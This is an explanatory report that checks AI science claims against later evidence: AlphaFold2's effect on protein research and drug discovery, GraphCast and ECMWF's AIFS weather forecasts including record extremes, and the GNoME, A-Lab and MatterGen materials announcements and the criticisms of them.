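General-purpose AI models have recently begun to predict structures too. Zheng (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that coding agents did reasonably well when they could search sequence and structure databases, and much worse when they could not. The agents were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts, so they lack anything as useful as AlphaFold2's confidence score. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that such models remember structures from their training data. This is a serious worry for any test that uses known structures, because they are all public.

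### Did predictions replace experiments?

AlphaFold's effects on research are easier to study than those of most AI systems because its predictions arrived nearly all at once. In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold2's code and 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later the free database held more than 200 million structures. Google DeepMind (2025) reports over 3 million users in more than 190 countries.

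Laboratories deposited experimental protein structures at about the same rate after AlphaFold2's release in July 2021, and perhaps slightly faster, although the rate should have fallen if predictions could replace experiments. Hill and Stein measured this in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where researchers must deposit a structure before journals will publish it. They counted 61,638 deposits between 2017 and early 2024, after removing near-duplicates, Covid-19 proteins and structures that were not proteins. Laboratories were not just finishing old projects, since more than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release. Leading journals also kept publishing experimental structures at about the same rate. Researchers did not shift much towards proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly. The average confidence score for the proteins they chose fell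 by only one point, on a scale where the typical spread is more than ten.

Hill and Stein admit that this could partly reflect habit, since a tenured crystallographer may keep doing crystallography whether or not more structures are needed. But the experimenters had also found a use for AlphaFold2 in their own work.

Most researchers who determine protein structures experimentally use X-ray crystallography, which requires them to work out the structure from a pattern of spots made by the X-rays. They usually make this easier with molecular replacement, which starts from the known structure of a similar protein. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins should share at least 30% of their sequence. Before AlphaFold2, researchers used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without such a relative than for proteins with one. By early 2024 the gap was below ten points.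 Among molecular-replacement structures that reported a starting model, more than half of those without a relative had used an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of those with one. It is hard to think of another cause for the narrower gap, given its timing and how much more often the predictions were used for proteins without a relative.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found in *AI in Science*, a study for the Innovation Growth Lab, that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted 45 to 49% more structures than other structural biologists, which seems inconsistent with a flat total. Better-funded or more inventive laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold2 first, which could explain part of the difference, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say that matching the groups on past publications may not remove this selection effect.

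The two findings are compatible even without selection. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers citing AlphaFold2. If those laboratories would have produced 100 structures without AlphaFold2 for every 145 they did produce, the 2024 total would have been only about 6% lower. Normal quarterly variation could easily hide an effect of that size.

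### Which proteins biologists study

Laboratories' choice of proteins changed more. For decades, a falling share of their projects had gone to proteins unlike any already in the archive. Sun and colleagues put the decline at 1.2 percentage points a year and found that it stopped after AlphaFold2's release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold2 and in proteins that it predicts with high confidence. Papers that do not cite it showed no clear break. The AlphaFold-linked structures were of lower average quality because researchers had taken on proteins that gave poorer X-ray data, and the quality was the same when the data were equally good.

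Hill and Stein asked whether the predictions also affected biologists who use structures but do not solve them. One such biologist, the biochemist Andrea Pauli, wanted to know how zebrafish sperm and egg cells recognise each other. Her laboratory had found an essential protein on the egg but not its counterpart on the sperm. AlphaFold's predictions suggested that Tmem81, a protein with no experimental structure and no known role in reproduction, was part of a group of three proteins involved. Further experiments supported this.

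To look for this on a large scale, Hill and Stein took 546,646 proteins from a curated database whose staff link each protein to the important papers about it. About 8% of the proteins in that database already had an experimental structure in 2021. AlphaFold2 added little for these, so they could serve as a control group for the rest. Hill and Stein left out papers about structures and compared how fast the number of papers about each group grew. To use invented numbers, if yearly papers about solved proteins rise from 1,000 to 1,100 (10%) and papers about unsolved ones rise from 100 to 134 (34%), the relative rise is about 22%, because 1.34 / 1.10 is about 1.22.

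The actual relative rise was 16 to 25% over the period after the release, depending on how one counts papers about several proteins, and had reached 35 to 40% by 2024. Hill and Stein summarise the range as 15 to 40%.

Before AlphaFold2, solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each as unsolved ones, so Hill and Stein compare growth rates, which had been similar in the two groups up to 2020. They also found that papers about unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers about solved ones, as one would expect if AlphaFold was the cause. A second comparison, between proteins just long enough for AlphaFold's database and proteins just too short, gave a result in the same direction but was far too imprecise to measure the size of the effect.

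Papers about unsolved proteins can increase relative to a control group without any increase in research as a whole. If a biologist drops a well-known protein to work on an obscure one, papers shift from solved proteins to unsolved ones, but the total number stays the same. The evidence that AlphaFold2 changed the direction of research is therefore stronger than the evidence that it accelerated research. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that publications rose by 2.5% for individual researchers linked to AlphaFold2 and 5.1% for laboratories, but the same doubts about selection apply.

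### From structure to drug

Hill and Stein then applied the same method to an early step in drug discovery, in which researchers test whether small molecules bind to a protein. They used ChEMBL, a public database of such tests, and found no significant shift towards the newly predicted proteins up to 2024. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies leave much of their testing unpublished, so they could have missed a moderate increase.

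The lack of approved drugs is not evidence either way, because a new drug normally takes 10 to 15 years to develop. Binding tests come much sooner, and one explanation for their absence is that laboratories had already solved the structures of the proteins worth targeting. Hill and Stein doubt this, because a US National Institutes of Health programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

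They think it more likely that a structure is of little use until biologists know what the protein does in a disease. Saquinavir, the first approved drug of its type against HIV, followed the usual order of events. Researchers first established that the virus needs a certain enzyme to produce infectious particles. That gave crystallographers a reason to work out the enzyme's structure, which they did in 1989. Chemists then designed molecules to fit its active site, and after animal studies and clinical trials saquinavir was approved in 1995, unusually fast because of the AIDS emergency. AlphaFold2 can shorten the work of finding a structure, but it does not show which protein to block or whether blocking it is safe. The growth in papers about disease and previously unsolved proteins, which Hill and Stein found from about 2023, may be the necessary groundwork, in which case the drug research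 would come later.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson give a somewhat more hopeful picture, although they measured citations, which are a long way from treatments. Papers linked to AlphaFold2 were about twice as likely as the baseline to receive a citation from a clinical article, and patents cited them 36.8% more often. However, they found no significant link with clinical citations for individual researchers and laboratories.

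### The end of the AlphaFold team

In the summer of 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. John Jumper, who had shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold2, had announced in June that he was moving to Anthropic. Others had gone to Isomorphic Labs or different projects at Google, many more than a year earlier. The database and the prediction server stayed open.

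Moult told Scientific American that the decision was "not surprising", because DeepMind had chosen a problem with a clear test of success. Marks said much the same and asked, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" Moult also doubted that the break-up would do much harm, since other people were now doing the work. Commercial motives may also have contributed. Giving AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction inside Google, where it brought prestige but little direct revenue.

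### The four checks

For AlphaFold2, with its successors where stated, the position in December 2026 is:

1. Reproduced by outsiders: passed. Researchers elsewhere have run the released code, rebuilt the method and extended it.
2. Holds on new cases: passed for single proteins, in the blind CASP rounds of 2022 and 2024. Not passed for antibody complexes, the binding of small molecules or proteins with several shapes, where the 2024 results were much weaker, even with AlphaFold3 available. First places in 2026 do not by themselves change this.
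3. Used by specialists: passed. About a fifth of the experimental structures deposited in 2024 came with papers citing AlphaFold2, and many crystallographers start from its predictions.
4. Promised effect seen: passed for predicting the structures of single proteins, which is what DeepMind said AlphaFold had solved. Partly passed for faster biological research, since biologists now study proteins they used to neglect but the gain in overall speed is uncertain. Not passed for drug discovery, where Hill and Stein found no increase in early testing on the newly predicted proteins.

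## Weather forecasting: from benchmark scores to daily use

Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, whereas protein researchers wait two years between CASP rounds. In November 2023 DeepMind announced GraphCast, a program that learned to forecast from records of past weather. *GraphCast* (Lam, 2023) described the program as "the most accurate 10-day global weather forecasting system in the world". DeepMind had compared it with the High Resolution Forecast (HRES) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services. Meteorologists generally considered HRES the best single forecast made from the laws of physics. By February 2025 ECMWF was issuing operational forecasts from a learned model of its own.

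### How the two kinds of forecast work

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state. Satellites, radar and weather stations measure only part of the atmosphere, so ECMWF adjusts a recent short forecast to fit the new measurements. This process, called data assimilation, produces a complete estimate called an "analysis". ECMWF's physics model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), then divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move, one short time step at a time. The high-resolution version of the IFS, called HRES, used grid points about 9 km apart and took around an hour to produce a ten-day forecast on a supercomputer.

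*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the announcement, describes a neural network that forecasts the weather without using equations of motion. The network takes the current state of the weather and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then treats that prediction as the current state and repeats, reaching ten days after 40 steps. Each state has 227 values, such as temperature and wind at different heights, for each of about a million points around the globe. DeepMind trained the network on 39 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, adjusting it to reduce the difference between its predictions and what ERA5 showed next. Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips, but a forecast takes less than a minute on one.

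GraphCast still depends on physics models in two ways. It was trained on ERA5, which ECMWF made by combining old observations with forecasts from a 2016 version of the IFS, and the starting state for a new forecast also comes from data assimilation. Some newer systems forecast directly from observations, but most learned models still need someone to run a physics model first.

### What the 90% measured

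Lam and colleagues chose 69 combinations of variable and height and scored each at 20 lead times (how far ahead the forecast looks), for a total of 1,380 targets. GraphCast had a lower error than HRES on 90.3% of them in 2018, a year outside its training data. Most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere, which had little weight in training. When the two highest levels were excluded, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining 1,180 targets.

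The 1,380 targets were not independent, since a model that predicts the wind well at one height will usually do so at the next. They also left out rain and snow, because ERA5's precipitation data have known biases. The test compared only single forecasts, but ECMWF also runs an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, which is especially useful at ten days and beyond. The results therefore supported a claim to the most accurate single forecast of the variables tested, which is narrower than the claim in the announcement. The paper was more careful than the announcement and said that GraphCast should not replace traditional methods.

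Lam also wrote that GraphCast could identify when temperatures would rise above the historical maximum for any place on Earth. The paper had tested milder extremes, mainly the hottest 2% of readings for a given place, month and time of day. GraphCast predicted these better than HRES did at five and ten days ahead, but worse at 12 hours ahead.

### Why squared error rewards smooth forecasts

The score behind the 90% was root mean square error (RMSE). To calculate it, one squares the error of each forecast, averages the squares and takes the square root:

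RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) squares each error before averaging, so large errors count heavily and cautious forecasts tend to score better. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing winds of 30 metres per second to the town it hits and 10 to the other. A forecaster who picks one town has no error half the time and is wrong by 20 in both towns the other half, for an RMSE of √200, or about 14. Forecasting 20 for both towns always gives an error of 10 in each, so the RMSE is 10. This forecast scores better, although neither town will have winds of 20 and neither is warned of winds of 30.

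The same holds for any uncertain quantity Y and forecast f, because

E[(Y − f)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − f)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term, the variance of Y, and the second term is zero when f is the average of the possible outcomes. DeepMind trained GraphCast to minimise squared error, so it learned to forecast something close to that average. At longer lead times the possible outcomes differ more, so its forecasts become blurrier. The equations in HRES do not blur its forecasts in this way, which puts it at a disadvantage on RMSE.

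To test how much smoothing contributed to GraphCast's lead, Lam and colleagues blurred both models' forecasts by whatever amount gave each the lowest RMSE. GraphCast still did better on 88.0% of the targets, so smoothing explains little of its lead on average weather. This conclusion doesn't extend to extremes, because averaging removes them.

### From experiment to daily service

ECMWF began running GraphCast and other outside models in 2023, and soon built its own, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the system ran four times a day from October 2023 and became operational on 25 February 2025. This version, AIFS Single, makes one forecast at a time and, like GraphCast, was trained to minimise squared error. An ensemble version that produces 51 forecasts followed on 1 July 2025 and runs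 alongside the physics-based IFS (ECMWF, 2025).

ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS had errors 5 to 15% lower than the IFS for most variables. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, put the improvement in precipitation forecasts at about 10%, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning. ECMWF was evaluating its own product, but the IFS is also an ECMWF model. The advantage also appears in comparisons with weather stations. Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, found that AIFS had 10 to 15% more skill for temperature near the ground, although it did worse than the IFS in mountainous terrain.

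AIFS predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones substantially better than the physics-based IFS but tends to make the storms too weak. This is to be expected, because its grid points are 31 km apart and cannot represent a storm's compact core as well as the IFS's 9 km grid can, and because it smooths its forecasts. Two days before Storm Éowyn hit Ireland in January 2025, AIFS Single placed the strongest winds better than the IFS, but Magnusson of ECMWF reports that its maximum was 33 metres per second, against 46 from the IFS. Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a second Atlantic storm in *Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts*. The ensemble version was more realistic but still smoothed the winds too much.

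In May 2026 an IFS upgrade showed how much the learned models depend on their starting data. The new analysis improved the IFS's own forecasts but made GraphCast's worse, because it differed from the data used to tune GraphCast, a case of distribution shift. AIFS had the same problem. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that errors in its temperature forecasts rose by up to 20% in tests before the upgrade. ECMWF largely fixed this by adding five months of trial data from the new analysis to the training. It also made AIFS Single's forecasts less smooth and accepted a slightly worse RMSE. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the less smooth forecasts as more useful.

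ECMWF stopped running GraphCast and the other outside models at the same time. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) explains that these models were increasingly out of date and that national services in Germany, Canada and the United States now run their own learned models.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Average scores are a poor guide to a model's accuracy on the rare days when a forecast matters most. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested the kind of event that GraphCast's announcement had mentioned. For every grid cell on land outside Antarctica, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 for each calendar month over 1979–2017. A reading in 2020 counted as a record if it went beyond the old limit for that place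 and month. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells and on several days, so the number of separate weather events was far smaller.

Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather (from Huawei) and Fuxi (from a team in Shanghai). They also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ECMWF's operational analysis. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times, and all three learned models beat it on wind. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest errors at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated those they did predict. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts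 were loosely limited to the range of the training data. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

But scoring a forecast only on days when a record fell can mislead. A forecaster who predicted record heat every day would do well on such a test, because false alarms on other days would never count. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To address it, Zhang and colleagues added tests that count false alarms, and HRES also scored best on those.

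*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the same three learned models. Biegert and colleagues first converted each forecast into probabilities, using the relationship between that model's past forecasts and the observed outcomes. If a model predicts 36°C whenever the temperature reaches 39°C, a forecaster who knows this can still issue the right warning. After this correction, GraphCast beat HRES on every type of monthly record and at every lead time tested. However, Biegert and colleagues fitted the correction to the same data they used for scoring, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contain rather than how well someone could have used them at the time. In a separate comparison for 2022, with all models starting from the same analysis, HRES remained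 the best at short lead times even after correction.

Zhang and colleagues did not test AIFS or any of the probabilistic models, which produce a range of possible outcomes. In Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Leonardo Olivetti, who researches AI forecasting at Uppsala University, described the three learned models as an "older generation". The study's title was therefore broader than its test. Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble with records, because those models learn from the same data.

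For heat, that expectation has not held up so far. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two Google models, an operational version of GenCast and the newer WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat in 2022. The comparison used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). For record heat three days ahead, the Google models' scores were 21% and 24% better than the ensemble's. Between 39 and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, against 9 to 21% for the Google models. A standard statistical correction reduced the ensemble's figure to 9 to 16%, but its Brier scores were still worse than the Google models'.

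The size of the learned models' advantage depends on which dataset they are scored against. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 622,799 and 795,818 heat records for 2022, but only 317,268 were in both. The learned models were clearly better when Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis, but the results were mixed with ERA5. Readings from 5,778 weather stations are better evidence, since neither model had trained on them directly. Against these readings, the learned models improved on the ensemble by 7 to 10% at three days ahead and by 16 to 19% at three and a half days. This is good evidence for heat in 2022, but it does not extend to wind, rain or cyclones.

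ECMWF's own study of extremes, *Comparing AIFS and high-resolution IFS (4.4km) simulations for 2-m temperature extremes* (Gascón, 2026), found that AIFS predicted extreme cold in Europe better than the IFS on flat land and mountain tops, but missed the cold air that collects in valleys at night. At one valley station, its three-day forecasts for winter nights were 5.3°C too warm on average, compared with 0.6°C for the IFS. For extreme heat, AIFS caught slightly more events than the IFS but raised many more false alarms. The older models that Zhang and colleagues tested understated heat, but the AIFS results show that not every learned model does.

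### Why the claim was quick to test

Forecasting centres had compared predictions with outcomes for decades before GraphCast, so scoring rules and a strong baseline already existed. A live forecast is also a blind test, because nobody knows the outcome when the model makes it. Each forecast can be checked within ten days, and new ones are made in the meantime.

Biegert and colleagues used 702 starting times from 2020 and 29,040 points on a coarse grid, which gave about 20 million pairs of forecast and outcome for each variable and lead time. Neighbouring points share the same weather, so the pairs are far from independent, but they still cover every season and many kinds of weather. Regular scoring shows when a model gets worse. In October 2025 ECMWF's advisory committee noted a small decline in the skill of AIFS and similar models over the previous 12 months.

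Forecasts of record-breaking weather take longer to test because records are rare and experts disagree about how to score the forecasts. ECMWF put a learned model into service fifteen months after the GraphCast announcement, but the announcement's claim about record heat was still disputed in 2026.

### The four checks

For GraphCast and the learned models that followed it, the position in December 2026 is:

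1. Reproduced by outsiders: passed. ECMWF ran GraphCast itself for almost three years, and other groups have built learned models that also beat physics-based forecasts on average.
2. Holds on new cases: passed for average accuracy, in daily forecasts scored against analyses and weather stations. For record heat, the original GraphCast did worse than HRES without correction, while newer probabilistic models did better than the physics-based ensemble in 2022. Not passed for cyclone intensity or the strongest storm winds, which AIFS still underestimates.
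3. Used by specialists: passed. ECMWF and several national weather services run learned models every day, though ECMWF still needs the IFS for its starting data and for fine detail.
4. Promised effect seen: passed for more accurate ten-day forecasts on average and better cyclone tracks. Partly passed for earlier warning of extremes, where the results differ by type of weather. Not passed for saving lives, which DeepMind described as a potential benefit and which forecast scores do not measure.

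## New materials: the GNoME and A-Lab announcements

Checking a predicted crystal can take months, because a chemist has to make it. In November 2023 DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystals, found with its program GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration). *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) called them "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge" and described about 380,000 of them as stable. The paper behind the announcement, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023), claimed "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

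On the same day, a team led from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 novel compounds in 17 days. Together, the two results suggested that computers could now propose new materials and robots could make them. In 2026 the A-Lab team corrected its paper and explained that "novel" had not necessarily meant new to science.

### How GNoME searched

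GNoME started from crystals already in databases, mainly the Materials Project, a public collection that Berkeley Lab had developed over more than a decade (Berkeley Lab, 2023). One part of the system replaced some or all of one element's atoms with atoms of another, which produced more than a billion candidates. A second part started from chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising formula.

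A neural network estimated the energy of each candidate. The best ones then went through density functional theory (DFT), a standard way of approximating how electrons behave in a material. DFT gives more reliable energies but takes far longer. Its results became training data for the next round. The share of the network's selections that were stable according to DFT rose from less than 6% at the start to more than 80% after six rounds.

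A low energy does not by itself make a crystal stable, because the same atoms might have an even lower energy as a mixture of other crystals. To take an invented example, suppose that the pure elements A and B have an energy of zero and that a known compound, AB, has an energy of −1.0 electronvolts per atom. Someone proposes a new compound, A₃B. Its four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, with an average energy of

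(2 × −1.0 + 2 × 0) / 4 = −0.5

If A₃B has an energy of −0.4, it can release energy by breaking up, so it counts as unstable, whereas at −0.6 it counts as stable. The convex hull is the line joining the lowest available energies across all compositions, and "stable" in GNoME's results means on that line. Stability in this sense is only a guide to which materials exist. Diamond is above the hull because carbon has a lower energy as graphite, but diamonds do not turn into graphite on any practical timescale.

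The 2.2 million crystals were stable compared with materials already in the databases, but only 381,000 remained stable when the new crystals were also compared with one another. For example, if GNoME found two versions of A₃B, with energies of −0.6 and −0.7, both would be below the old hull, but only the second would be on the new one.

The announcement's figure of 800 years seems to come from the larger count, 2.2 million. Computational searches had added 28,000 stable crystals over the previous decade, or 2,800 a year, and 2.2 million divided by 2,800 is 786. However, those 28,000 included only crystals that remained stable when compared with one another. The comparable figure for GNoME is 381,000, which gives 136 years.

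### Predicted, stable, made and useful

Merchant and Cubuk described the crystals as "discovered", which can mean that a program predicted a crystal, a calculation found it stable, a laboratory made it, or someone found a use for it. Calculations found 2.2 million of GNoME's crystals stable relative to previously known materials, and 381,000 still stable when the new crystals were included in the comparison. Laboratories had made 736 of the crystals. The team had selected 528 potential lithium conductors for batteries by their calculated properties, so these were still predictions.

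The 736 crystals that other researchers made independently are good evidence that GNoME can predict real crystals. Merchant and colleagues found the matches in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main archive of crystals determined by experiment. GNoME had started from databases as they stood in 2021, so its training data probably didn't include these crystals. The 736 are about 0.2% of the 381,000 predictions, but this is not a success rate, because hardly anyone had tried to make the rest. Chemists seldom publish failures, so nobody knows how many of GNoME's crystals they had tried and failed to make.

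### Objections to the list

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, believable and useful. Of the 384,870 entries in GNoME's published list, 18,138 contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and extremely scarce. Another 23,529 contained technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these entries make up about 11% of the list, which is embarrassing but not enough to discredit the whole list.

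The objection about novelty affects far more of the list. Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random and found a known crystal with a closely related structure for every one. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than 74% of all entries had such a relative, the chance of this result would be less than 5%. According to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, DeepMind replied that it had deliberately put new elements into known structures and stood by all the claims in its paper. That is a fair answer where the new elements really produce a different compound, but in many entries they probably do not.

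One of GNoME's crystals, TbSmSeO₂, has terbium and samarium atoms in separate, fixed positions. But the two elements carry the same charge and are nearly the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly be scattered at random over the same positions, which chemists call disorder. The disordered crystal would have the same structure as a known compound of lanthanum, selenium and oxygen, with terbium and samarium in place of the lanthanum.

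GNoME missed this because its DFT calculations apply to absolute zero. At higher temperatures a crystal settles into the arrangement with the lowest free energy,

F = E − TS

where E is energy, T is temperature and S is entropy, which is larger the more ways there are to arrange the atoms. Scattering equal numbers of two elements at random adds an entropy of k ln 2 for each shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. In a furnace at 1,000 kelvins, TS is therefore about 0.06 electronvolts per position. Unless the ordered arrangement saves more energy than that, disorder wins, and elements as alike as terbium and samarium gain very little from being in order.

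Artificial ordering also makes crystals less symmetrical, so Cheetham and Seshadri could use symmetry to check the whole list. The list's four most common symmetry types all lack a centre of symmetry and together account for about a third of the entries. Among the 24 most common types in the ICSD, only one lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for 1% of known structures.

Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, trained a neural network on experimental crystals from the ICSD to predict disorder from the chemical formula. It was right for 90% of the crystals held back for testing, whereas calling every crystal ordered would have been right for 65%. It predicted that 80 to 84% of GNoME's crystals would be disordered, depending on the confidence threshold for calling a crystal disordered.

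If that is right, 16 to 20% of the 380,000 stable crystals would remain as predicted:

380,000 × 0.16 ≈ 61,000

380,000 × 0.20 = 76,000

Before GNoME, the databases contained 48,000 stable crystals, most of them also calculated rather than made. Adding 61,000 to 76,000 would multiply that number by about 2.3 to 2.6, compared with nearly nine in the announcement. This would still be a large addition if laboratories can make the crystals.

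The estimate is uncertain. Jakob and colleagues ran their network on a longer version of the list, with 554,054 crystals, and the share may differ in the shorter one. GNoME's formulas are also very unlike those in the ICSD, which Jakob and colleagues acknowledge makes the prediction less reliable. They also left out another kind of disorder, in which atoms occupy only some of the available positions, so the true share could be higher.

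Jakob and colleagues point out that the ordered version of a crystal can still help to estimate the disordered crystal's properties, and they call databases such as GNoME's invaluable. But disorder can remove the property that made a prediction interesting. They cite LiMoN₂, which another group had proposed as a superconductor before finding that disorder spoils its superconductivity.

In a 2025 feature in Nature, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's lead developers, accepted that many of the crystals would probably turn out to be disordered. He described the list as a guide to compounds worth investigating, which is valuable but much less than DeepMind's announcement had claimed. DeepMind repeated that other researchers had made more than 700 of the crystals and added that GNoME had helped to guide the synthesis of several new caesium compounds. The caesium compounds are more relevant to GNoME's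 usefulness, because chemists had made the 700 without its help. Jonathan Godwin, who left DeepMind in 2022 to found a materials company, thought it "pretty implausible" to describe 2.2 million things as new materials when nobody had made them.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab might have shown that laboratories could quickly turn such candidates into real compounds. It took its targets from the Materials Project and checked their stability against DeepMind's data, so it was more a test of this kind of prediction in general than of GNoME.

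*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the A-Lab worked. Software trained on recipes from more than 24,000 publications proposed up to five ways to make each target. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays into a characteristic pattern of peaks. Other software compared the pattern with those expected for the target and for known compounds. If the target made up more than half of the product, the attempt counted as a success. Otherwise the A-Lab adjusted the recipe and tried again. The team first reported 41 successes from 58 targets, or 71%.

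Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the X-ray results and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They looked most closely at 36 products that the team had classed as full successes, two of them made with human help, and found at least one of four faults in 35:

| Fault | Products affected, out of 36 |
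|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms were in the predicted order, although chemists already knew a disordered version | 24 |
| A very poor match between the calculated and measured X-ray patterns | 18 |
| The team had replaced the predicted structure with a different one to match the pattern | 8 |
| The ICSD already contained the compound | 3 |

Five of the products were related to Naples yellow, a lead pigment, and chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. One of the A-Lab's compounds was predicted to contain tin and antimony in a specific order, but X-rays barely distinguish the two elements, so the measurement could not show whether they were ordered or mixed at random. Leeman and colleagues argue that in such cases the known compound is the better explanation.

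They admitted a weakness in their own analysis. They had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, so they did not claim that their alternative explanations were final. This matters more for identifying exactly what was in each sample than for judging novelty, because a team that announces a new compound has to rule out the known ones.

Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the project, replied in Nature that "A-Lab made the compounds that it claimed it made". He said that researchers normally count a disordered version of an ordered prediction as a success. That is a sensible rule for testing whether a robot can make what someone asks for, but a poor one for claiming a discovery, since the disordered version may have been known for decades.

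In 2026, Szymanski and colleagues published a formal *Author Correction*, explaining that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". They dropped one compound because it had been in the training data, which left 40 reported successes from 57 targets. They then reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 and judged the other four inconclusive. Outside reviewers checked the reanalysis. The success rate fell from 71% to 63%, and "novel materials" in the paper's title was changed to "inorganic materials". The corrected text also mentions earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

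The correction supports Ceder on most of the identifications and Leeman and colleagues on novelty. The robot still made 36 of 57 requested compounds in 17 days with little human help, which is impressive automation. The results also give reason for caution about calculated stability, because the more stable targets were not clearly easier to make. However, all 57 were on or close to the hull, so the range of stability was narrow.

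The original claim persists despite the correction. A summary line on the corrected paper mentions 41 novel compounds, and *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a February 2026 review, credits the A-Lab with 41 new compounds.

### MatterGen and a study that MIT disowned

In January 2025 Microsoft researchers published MatterGen, a program that designs crystals with properties the user asks for. To demonstrate it, they had a predicted compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, TaCr₂O₆, made. They reported that the product was disordered, so they knew about the problem that had affected the GNoME and A-Lab results.

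The Microsoft team nevertheless missed an older compound. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that the product has the same structure as TaCrO₄, which chemists first reported in 1971. That compound was in the database the team used to check whether its predictions were new, and MatterGen's training data included three ordered versions of it. The ratio of tantalum to chromium is 1:2 in the predicted formula and 1:1 in the old compound. Juelsholt reanalysed Microsoft's X-ray data and got a ratio of about 43:57, closer to the old compound than to the prediction. The Microsoft team had set the thermal motion of the atoms to zero, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated ratio.

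Nobody had reported the exact 1:2 composition before, so one could call it new in a narrow sense. Juelsholt rejects this because chemists already knew that tantalum and chromium mix over a wide range of ratios in this structure, and anyone can name another ratio. The old compound also resists compression slightly better, which was the property Microsoft wanted. However, the error discredits the demonstration more than MatterGen itself, because Juelsholt found no other known compounds among its published predictions, apart from some iron oxides that the Microsoft team had itself flagged as probably disordered.

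In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that it had no confidence in the data or results of *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper one of its doctoral students had posted in November 2024, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The paper had seemed to give economists strong evidence that AI was already speeding up materials research in industry. It described a large company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Neither the paper nor its withdrawal is evidence about whether AI speeds up this research.

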